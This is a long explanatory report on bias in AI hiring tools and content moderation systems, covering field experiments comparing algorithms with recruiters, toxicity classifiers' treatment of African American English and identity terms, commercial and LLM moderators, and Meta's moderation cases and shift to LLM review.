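Cowgill ran one of the few experiments that compare an algorithm directly with human screeners. A large company hiring software engineers trained a model on its past applications to predict who would pass its interviews. For a random selection of applicants, the company then followed the model's predictions over the decisions of experienced résumé screeners, so some people got an interview only because of the model. Neither they nor their interviewers knew this.

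These applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those both the model and the screeners had picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The company hired more women and more people from racial minorities and less prestigious colleges. The largest gains came from applicants whom the screeners usually rejected but occasionally let through. This fits Cowgill's theory that inconsistent human decisions give a model the evidence it needs to correct a bias.

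The experiment also showed that a model's internal weights can be misleading. A model may deduct points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalize inexperience more. Similarly, we can't tell from the penalty Amazon's models gave the word "women's" whether women would have done worse under the models than they did with Amazon's recruiters. Finding out would have required comparing the two.

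This result comes from one company hiring for one kind of work. Its model predicted who would pass an interview, which is a better label than whether a screener liked the candidate. A vendor that trains its model on screeners' decisions can't assume it will get the same result.

In the simulation by Li and colleagues, algorithms were better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but only the model with a bonus for uncertainty also chose more Black and Hispanic applicants. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the company's applicants but under 5% of its hires, so the human process was hardly a neutral baseline.

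The researchers also tested whether recruiters saw something in the rejected applicants' résumés that the data left out. They could do this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more generous than others. If the strict screeners had been good at spotting hidden weaknesses, the applicants they let through should have done better in interviews, but they did no better. Among applicants who got an interview, there was almost no relationship between how much recruiters would have favored them and whether the company hired them.

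The models were not especially accurate either. Given one interviewee the company hired and one it didn't, the standard model initially ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did better than the recruiters mainly because the recruiters' choices predicted hiring so poorly.

### Letting an AI ask the questions

Newer experiments test AI in interviews. In the largest one, a company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines had an AI voice agent interview some applicants and a human interview others. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, report that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. The comparison covered 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's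 *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that 18% more people started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would produce worse results.

The AI conducted the interviews, but human recruiters evaluated every one and decided whom to hire. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can conduct a useful interview, but it doesn't show whether software evaluates women the same way as men, or Black applicants the same way as White applicants.

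*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot et al., 2025) reports two experiments on the platform of micro1, a recruitment company that employs two of the paper's authors. In the first, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters then saw only the résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiter had chosen whom interviewed the shortlisted applicants, and passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

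The difference is large, but so few people were shortlisted that the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. In the second experiment, with 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job, the gain was 20 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In both experiments, about 75% of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so employers had in effect moved some of the work of screening to applicants.

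### The same interviews, scored by an AI and by recruiters

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of human and machine judgement. In 2024 the researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to five standard questions. A widely used commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters then scored the same set of about 1,000 interviews on the same criteria.

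| | Men | Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who completed the interview | 59% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top 25% | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| AI's top 25% | 48.1% | 37.4% |

The difference was wider in the top 10%, where the AI's list was 42.2% men. That comparison is less reliable, because the recruiters gave so many applicants the same high score that their top 10% and top 25% were the same list.

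A more diverse shortlist could mean that the recruiters were biased or that the AI favored women and minorities. To find out whose scores were better, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The AI scores also better predicted which unemployed applicants would find work.

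This is only weak evidence in the AI's favor. Its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. When the researchers put both sets of scores into one model, the AI's advantage on this outcome fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Other employers decided who got those jobs, and some may have relied on the same AI, since more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used the same interview platform. If so, the scores partly predicted decisions the AI had influenced.

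The AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters heard or watched the applicants, so some of the difference may come from how people react to a voice or a face. The recruiters were also less consistent. Their score for the first answer largely determined their scores for the other four, and their judgements became less predictive as the day went on. The AI was trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so it may have averaged out some of these inconsistencies, much as Cowgill's theory predicts.

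However, women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Only 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, whereas 68% of those invited to a live online interview took part, and 85% of those who only had to confirm that they were still interested did so. Telling applicants that an AI would score the recording made no significant difference. A selection rate based on completed interviews would miss the women who dropped out, so a tool could favor women in its scores while the recorded format made them more likely than men to drop out.

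In an earlier experiment, Avery and coauthors found that women were relatively more likely to complete an application when they expected an AI to assess them. Showing the AI's scores to human evaluators also closed a gender gap that had disadvantaged women.

By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters with automated matching on a real recruitment platform and found that the recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the AI's. The tools in these studies did different jobs and learned from different data, so a good result for one is not a reason to trust another. To know which is fairer, an employer would have to compare its own tool with its own recruiters on the same applicants.

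## How do moderation models come to penalise some groups' speech and images?

Hiring models often learn from managers' decisions, while moderation models learn from people whom a company or university pays to label thousands of posts as toxic or harmless. These annotators usually aren't told who wrote a post or to whom. If they mistake one group's ordinary way of talking for hostility, the model learns to connect that group's words with the "toxic" label and flags harmless posts that contain them. Even when every label is right, a model can learn to flag harmless posts containing a word such as "gay" if the word appears mostly in insults in the training data.

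### From the annotator to the flagged post

The best-documented case concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless, but Perspective was trained on ratings from annotators who saw only the text.

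Sap and colleagues then examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers. In the smaller one, at least three crowd workers had labeled each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Twitter accounts don't usually state the user's race, so a program estimated from the wording how likely each tweet was to be AAE. The higher this estimate, the more likely the tweet was to carry the "offensive" label (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back:

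| Mistake | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly called "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 17.9% |
| Larger collection: wrongly called "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

"Wrongly" here means that the classifier's label differed from the annotators', so the table may understate the problem if the annotators were too harsh on AAE. The researchers also ran the classifier trained on the smaller collection on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. It was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive when the author was African American as when the author was White.

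Missing context explains some of the annotators' harshness. Sap and colleagues had new crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet. Some workers saw only the text, some were also told that a tweet was probably in AAE, and others had to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those who considered race. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

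### A few words explain part of the gap

Two of the people who had compiled the smaller collection later audited it along with four other collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of the five. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on their own collection labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. In nine of eleven comparisons across the five classifiers, AAE tweets received the negative label significantly more often.

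Nobody had labeled these test tweets, so the study can't show how many of the flags were mistakes. A difference in vocabulary accounts for some of the gap. One variant of the N-word, ending in "-a", appeared 15 times as often in the AAE tweets, and Black speakers typically use it innocuously. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing this word, most gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on their own collection labeled 57.8% of these AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, another classifier labeled 7.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

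The bias can start before anyone labels a tweet. Abuse is rare, so researchers often search for tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms. Speakers of African American English (AAE) use some of those words casually, so the search picks up many of their tweets. The training data then contains many AAE tweets that annotators labelled offensive and few that nobody would object to.

Choosing annotators with more expertise did not solve this. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one of the five collections, but the classifier trained on it still flagged AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% and 1.2%).

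### Words that name a group

A model can penalise posts for whom they mention as well as for the dialect they are written in. An early Jigsaw model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the model's training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

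About 9.6% of comments in a sample from the same source were toxic. If that share also holds for the training data, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic is roughly:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A model that treats the word itself as a sign of toxicity will therefore usually be right on this data, even if annotators labeled every comment correctly. By the same calculation, only about 11% of comments containing "black" were toxic, close to the average, so this kind of bias can be severe for one group and nearly absent for another.

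Dixon and colleagues point out that the effect on users depends on what a website does with the scores. If it deletes every comment that scores above a cut-off, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than other comments.

### Photos of women

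Image classifiers learn in much the same way, from pictures that people have labelled. Two journalists tested tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photos for The Guardian's *There Is No Standard* (2023). Some of these tools rate how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is, and a platform can use the rating to limit how many people see the picture. Microsoft's tool gave a photo of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and a photo of two men in underwear 14%. It also labelled a US National Cancer Institute picture showing how to do a breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82% confidence.

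One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then posed for a more controlled test. Microsoft's tool scored him below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was held next to him. The tool evidently treated the bra itself as sexual.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested that straight men had probably labeled the training photos, or that the labelers came from a more conservative culture. The companies had not said who the labelers were, so this is a guess. Microsoft disputed that there was a gender gap, saying its initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. The Guardian's examples show serious mistakes, but the journalists picked the photos themselves and didn't report error rates for a representative sample, so we can't tell from their test how common such mistakes are.

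### How an average hides the gap

A platform manager who looks only at the overall false positive rate could easily miss a large gap. Suppose AAE posts make up 5% of a platform's harmless posts, and the model wrongly flags 10% of them but only 5% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.25%

If African American English (AAE) posts make up one in twenty harmless posts, and a model wrongly flags 10% of them but 5% of the rest, it wrongly flags 5.25% of harmless posts overall. That is close to the 5% rate most users experience, although AAE speakers face twice that risk. Even if the model flagged 20% of harmless AAE posts, the overall rate would rise only to 5.75%. Reading a sample of mistakes might not help much either, because at the original rates AAE posts make up fewer than one in ten of the wrongly flagged posts. To see that this share is too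 high, a reviewer would have to know that AAE posts make up only one in twenty harmless posts.

In the larger collection in Sap and colleagues' study, the overall rate of 6.6% is close to the 4.5% for white-aligned tweets and hides the 26.0% for African American English (AAE).

Overall accuracy can be more misleading still. On the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%), although it wrongly called AAE tweets offensive five times as often. This can happen when annotators have labelled nearly all of a group's tweets offensive. If 90 of 100 AAE tweets are labelled offensive, a model that catches 88 of them and wrongly flags 5 of the 10 harmless ones is right 93 times out of 100. Someone who took the accuracy figures as proof of fairness would overtrust the model for the group whose tweets it wrongly flags more often.

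### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation as a service instead of building their own model. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five such services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. The table shows their error rates on comments from news sites and on a collection that focuses on stereotypes and implied hate:

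| Service | News comments: harmless flagged | News comments: toxic missed | Implied hate: harmless flagged | Implied hate: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service, which is separate from Perspective, made some of the worst group-level errors. In one test it labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, when only 200 were.

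Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity words in sentences to isolate the effect of naming a group, much as résumé researchers swap names. The services generally scored a harmless sentence higher when it mentioned a minority than when it mentioned the corresponding majority. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Jigsaw's researchers had described the problem about seven years earlier. Words for women or Black people had comparatively small effects, and words for Latino people often lowered the score.

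A service can show only a small effect for the word "Black" and still treat Black users unfairly. The services also tended to flag harmless AAE, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (posts that answer or condemn abuse). A test that only swaps neutral group names misses these mistakes.

Some of the labels in the test data are open to dispute. Two of the researchers read a sample of posts that the services had flagged but the test data labelled harmless, and they judged between 2% and 13% of them hateful, depending on the service. The services may also have changed since 2024.

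Google will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026 and won't offer direct help with migration, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In 2021 the service handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers have included the New York Times. Researchers have also used its scores to measure how toxic other AI systems are. After the shutdown, outsiders will no longer be able to rerun the earlier tests on it.

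### LLMs as moderators

When a platform uses an LLM to moderate content, the decisions depend partly on which model the platform chooses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on identical content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they classified as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work. Other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. One site might therefore remove a post that another would leave up.

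LLMs also flag harmless comments that contain no slur or insult. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that such comments made up about half of GPT-4o's false positives. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged the comment "Yes you are." toxic when it appeared alone. The researchers suspected that models use associations to fill in missing context, so they asked three models to imagine who had written each short comment and in what situation.

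For wrongly flagged comments, the imagined situations leaned toward politics, toward women more than men, and slightly away from race. This evidence is indirect, because a model's imagined scenario may not be the reason it flagged a comment, but it suggests that LLMs are not simply oversensitive to every identity topic. When the researchers asked the models to explain their mistakes, the answers were generic and would have taught a moderator little about the cause.

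### Dialect bias after overt bias has faded

Developers have trained LLMs to avoid openly racist statements, but this may not change how the models respond to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which models described African Americans comparatively positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested that they were Black. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. A platform that tested such a model only with the word "Black" could wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

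Some of the measured dialect bias may be a response to swearing or informality rather than to dialect. Hofmann and others compared tweets in African American English (AAE) with versions that crowd workers had rewritten in standard English. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found that the workers had often made the tweets more formal and removed swear words. In over 10% of the pairs, the AAE version contained more common swear words than the rewritten one.

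*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports how six open models labeled the sentiment of AAE tweets and of machine translations that native speakers had spot-checked. The models labeled the two versions differently in 15% to 53% of pairs. A different label is not always a harsher one, and sentiment is not the same as toxicity, but a model that misreads a tweet's sentiment could also misjudge whether the tweet is an attack.

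Dialect can even make a model more permissive. Haq and Saldías gave two small open models the same writing tasks but varied the signals of the user's identity. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused when the instructions were in African American English (AAE). The experiment measured chatbot refusals, so it doesn't show how either model would moderate posts. None of these dialect studies measured how often a leading model of late 2026 flags harmless AAE posts.

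### Abuse that goes undetected

A model that relies on group names will tend to miss abuse that avoids them. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services struggled with hate expressed through stereotypes, sarcasm or code words. Positive words such as "lucky" or "brave" could also lead a service to allow a hateful sentence. In these tests, the services often failed to protect disabled people and LGBTQ people, and they were also especially likely to flag LGBTQ people's harmless posts. The same group can therefore have ordinary posts removed while still being exposed to abuse.

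In the 2024 tests, the services generally handled text about women more accurately than text about other groups. But *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that two LLM-based classifiers missed attacks on women more often than attacks on other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, when the hateful sentences were identical except for the group named. High overall accuracy also hid this gap.

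Dialect can also affect which abuse gets through. In Sap and colleagues' smaller collection, the classifier failed to flag 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had called hateful or offensive, but only 1.1% of the AAE tweets they had labelled the same way. If the annotators were right about these tweets, the classifier missed white-aligned abuse more often, as well as wrongly flagging harmless AAE more often.

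### Why fixes conflict

Suppose a slur appears in 1,000 posts on a platform. In 900 of them, members of the group it targets use it among themselves, and in the other 100, outsiders use it to insult them. If the wording looks the same, a model that uses only the text must either flag the 900 harmless posts or pass the 100 abusive ones, wherever the cut-off is set.

Knowing who is speaking to whom would help, but the platform would have to collect or guess people's race and treat the same words differently depending on it. Davidson and colleagues discuss this problem with the "-a" variant of the N-word. Their 2017 labeling scheme let annotators call a tweet offensive without calling it hateful. Critics objected that annotators should not label the word offensive at all, because it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues accept that a platform should not penalize Black users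 for saying it, but ask what should happen when a white user says it about a Black user.

Raising the toxicity score at which posts are flagged may reduce the harm without removing the gap between groups, and it would also let more abuse through. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran an older open model on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard English. The AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others, and the model flagged more of them at every cut-off except the extremes. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so the real false positive rates are unknown.

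### How well the fixes have worked

Retraining on better-balanced data has produced a measurable but partial improvement. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the identity terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. To measure the result, they compared the false positive rate for each term t with the overall rate and added up the differences:

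disparity = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

If every term had the same false positive rate, the sum would be zero. The added passages cut it from 74.13 to 52.94, or by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The retrained model was almost as good as before at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. However, the researchers had to choose the identity terms by hand, and the method does nothing for a dialect or for a term they left out.

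Later tests of Perspective are consistent with some lasting benefit from Jigsaw's work on this problem. In Hartmann and colleagues' sample, neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. But the services differ in many other ways that could explain the gap, and Perspective missed more than half of the implied hate.

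Telling annotators about dialect made them less likely to call AAE tweets offensive, but Sap and colleagues did not train a new model on the revised labels, so it is unclear how much users would benefit. The method also depends on software that can recognize the dialect, and some of the tweets annotators excused may have been abusive.

There is even less evidence for prompting. The closest test is in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which measured whether models were more likely to continue an AAE text in AAE or in standard English. Prompting and further training both helped less than adding a direction associated with AAE to the model's internal activity, a method related to the edit that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models. Adding the direction improved the match between the dialect of the text and that of its continuation about twice as much as the best alternative.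 The study did not test whether this method also reduces false flags on harmless posts.

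## What has gone wrong in moderation on real platforms?

Outside researchers can run sample posts through a moderation model, but usually only the platform knows whose posts it has taken down. The public learns about real removals from leaked company research, Oversight Board cases, surveys of users and the platforms' own statistics. Most of this evidence concerns Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021. The clearest signs of racial bias come from leaks, which outsiders can't easily check, and Meta's published statistics don't cover race or gender.

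### Account bans on Instagram

In mid-2019 a team at Facebook studied proposed rules for the software that automatically disables Instagram accounts for offenses such as bullying and hate speech. The team found that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely than apparently white users to lose their accounts. NBC News reported this in July 2020, based on interviews with current and former employees, who said managers told the team to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share the result with colleagues. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* and Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram's Racist Algorithm* summarize the story.

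The Hill writes that the company then introduced the system despite the finding, but according to Gizmodo, Instagram adopted a revised version and the company barred employees from testing it for racial bias. If Gizmodo is right, the 50% figure describes rules that Instagram never applied in that form, and perhaps nobody knows whether the revision narrowed the gap.

Facebook called the team's method flawed but did not deny halting the research. Alex Schultz, a vice president, told The Hill that the company had not ignored the findings and had set "additional standards" for analyzing bias rigorously and ethically.

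The method was limited because the researchers had to infer each user's race from activity on the platform. A higher rate of bans also doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of mistaken bans, so someone would still have had to examine the disabled accounts to learn how many had broken the rules. These limits were reasons to continue the research, but according to the employees, the managers ended it. The case is good evidence that Facebook was warned of racial bias, but weak evidence of how much bias Instagram's users faced.

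### Hate speech that stayed up

Software also makes the opposite mistake and leaves abuse online. In 2021, the Washington Post used internal documents to describe a two-year Facebook project called "worst of the worst". The project's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users found most harmful, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people.

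Facebook's software mostly found hate speech about White people and men. According to one document from April 2020, statements of contempt, inferiority or disgust about these groups made up roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal, though the period covered is unclear. A July 2019 chart leaked to NBC shows a similar pattern. As Gizmodo describes it, the software removed a higher proportion of attacks on White people than users reported, and a lower proportion of attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people.

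The rules were part of the explanation, because they treated insults to White people the same as insults to Black people. The software was also better at detecting common, milder remarks such as "men are pigs" than rarer, more harmful ones. Facebook had also decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it couldn't reliably tell abuse from friendly use among members of the group they target. That decision protected Black users from losing harmless posts but also exposed them to more racist abuse.

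Facebook's public statistics did not show this. In 2019 the company said its algorithms proactively caught more than 80% of hate speech. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* now defines this proactive rate as the share of violating posts Meta found before anyone reported them, out of all those it acted on. The rate excludes abuse that Meta never acts on. Software that found a thousand "men are pigs" comments and missed every racist slur could therefore have a proactive rate of 100%.

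In December 2019 the researchers proposed limiting automatic removal to attacks on five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Facebook would still delete direct threats against anyone. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. They did agree to stop automatically removing comments about White people, men and Americans.

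The company's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the full plan would have meant fewer automated removals of hate speech, such as statements that women are inferior. His objection has some merit, because the plan would have ended the automatic deletion of comments against women and Mexicans. It would have narrowed a racial gap partly by giving women less protection. But a document prepared for Kaplan also listed the risk of a backlash from "conservative partners", so the loss of these removals may not have been the executives' only concern.

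Facebook's "race-blind" practices also led it to delete harmless posts by people of color, according to Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. Black users had complained for years that the software mistook their posts about racism for hate speech. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, told the Post that Facebook dismissed such complaints, asking, "Do you have data to support that?"

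Facebook was the only party that could have had such data. It did not show the project's findings even to the civil rights auditors it had hired in 2018. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, said the company told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. The Post's reporters saw internal documents, so their evidence about abuse left online is stronger than the employees' recollections about Instagram. The evidence about Black users' deleted posts is weaker, and the reports give no error rate for those deletions.

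A more recent case shows that racist abuse can still get past both software and people. In May 2025, a Facebook user in Brazil and an Instagram user in Ireland used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Twelve people reported the first post and 62 reported the second. According to the Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, Meta's classifiers identified both posts but took no action, and human reviewers then left them up. Meta removed them only after the Board took up the cases. The Board recommended that Meta audit its training data and add examples of hateful emojis in all languages. Its findings cover only two posts, so they don't show how common such failures are.

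### What users report

Researchers can also ask users about removals without the platform's cooperation. In two surveys published in 2021, Oliver Haimson and colleagues found that Black, transgender and politically conservative people in the United States reported more removals of posts or accounts than other users did.

The three groups reported losing different kinds of posts. Conservatives often reported losing posts that platforms' rules prohibited, such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender users reported losing posts about transgender or queer issues, as well as pictures that they believed followed the rules but platforms treated as adult content. The posts Black users reported losing were often about racism or racial justice.

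The content of the removed posts matters because a count of removals alone would have made the three groups look equally mistreated. The surveys can't fully establish that content, since they rely on users' memories and on users' own judgement of whether a post broke the rules. Users also often don't know whether software or a person removed something. Still, the Black respondents' reports match the complaints that civil rights groups had been making to Facebook.

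### Women's health and women's images

One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases concerned an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. It had eight photographs with descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five showed uncovered female nipples. Meta's rules allowed such images for medical and educational purposes, including breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post anyway, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top.

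The Oversight Board advised Meta to get better at detecting text within images, and Meta introduced changes in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the changes helped send to human reviewers another 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. That suggests the first mistake was one of many, though the Board doesn't report how many of the posts the reviewers left up.

Meta's general ban treated women's bodies differently by covering female nipples but not male ones, and the classifier failed to apply the exception that protected information about women's health. The Board's finding is solid evidence of both problems, but one case and a count of 2,500 can't show how often Meta wrongly removes pictures of women compared with those of men.

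Women can also suffer when the software does too little. In July 2024 the Board decided two cases about sexual images of women made or altered with AI, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had removed the American image and added it to a database that automatically finds copies. It removed the Indian image only after the Board selected the case, and added it to the database only after the Board asked. Meta said that it had relied on media reports to identify the American image and that there were none about the Indian one. The Indian woman received much less protection, and a private individual would be even less likely to have press coverage.

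### Arabic, Hebrew and the al-Shifa video

The best evidence of unequal removal rates from someone with access to Meta's records concerns language. In 2022 the consultancy BSR published an independent review, commissioned by Meta, of the company's moderation during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and more often failed to act on harmful content in Hebrew. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR described the bias as unintentional.

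Language is a proxy for ethnicity here, so the finding is more relevant to ethnic bias than to the Black-white gap that most American research measures. The company chose to build a classifier for only one of the languages, so the unequal treatment began before any classifier could make a mistake.

When war began in October 2023, Meta's emergency settings lowered the confidence thresholds for enforcing its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The settings applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Oversight Board overturned the automated removal of the al-Shifa hospital video and the removal of a video showing hostages Hamas had taken from Israel. Meta restored the hostage video with a warning screen but kept it out of recommendations, so fewer people would see it.

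In both cases, Meta acted on classifier scores after deliberately lowering its thresholds, which made the scores a less reliable basis for removal. In the al-Shifa case, no person looked at the post even after the user objected. With only one post from each side, the two cases are not evidence that the lower thresholds hurt one group more.

### How one reviewer's mistake spread

Software can also multiply a person's mistake. Meta keeps images and videos it has already made a decision about in databases called Media Matching Service banks. When someone uploads a matching item, the system automatically applies that bank's decision.

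In one case, a human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon depicting police violence in Colombia to a bank of prohibited content. The system then removed the cartoon wherever it found a match. Of the users affected, 215 appealed and 98% of them won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board.

This case shows overtrust because Meta kept giving full weight to a database entry after its own appeal results had shown the entry to be wrong. It does not show race or gender bias, since nothing suggests that the reviewer's mistake or the removals affected one group more than others. But the same mechanism could spread a biased decision if a reviewer misread a post in African American English (AAE) or a picture of a woman's body.

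### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta used LLMs for moderation on a smaller scale before it decided to rely on them more heavily. By 2025 it was using them to recheck content, mainly posts that other systems had flagged for removal. This could save harmless posts from deletion, but it would have done little about abuse that the classifiers had let through, such as the monkey emojis.

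In March 2026, Meta said in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. These vendors, such as Accenture, employ people to review posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still make the most complex and consequential decisions.

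In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company wanted them to handle nine out of ten for certain types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes the report, adds that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If reviewers had often upheld the removal of harmless AAE posts, the models could learn to do the same.

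The table lists the accuracy figures Meta has given since late 2025. "Precision" is the share of removed content that broke the rules.

| Period or date | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Most removals worldwide |
| March 2026 | Over 60% fewer mistakes than review teams | Early tests on adult sexual solicitation |
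| End of June 2026 | Precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Most removals worldwide |
| November 2026 | 13% fewer mistakes than humans, 10% more violations found | Average in the latest tests |

The 60% figure applies to a single kind of content, and the later average of 13% is much smaller. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes, the newer systems would make 87 on average. Meta has not said how many mistakes the reviewers made, or how the results varied between types of content.

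Some Meta employees dispute that moderation has steadily improved. In November they told The Guardian that the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or more, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one employee who called the situation "really a mess". Meta rejected the criticism, cited its test results and said that claims of political bias were baseless.

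The employees see the system from the inside, but they make allegations and don't give error rates. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise may reflect more mistakes, or more people may have heard of the group and reported to it. Neither source shows whether the new systems treat Black users or women worse than the old ones did.

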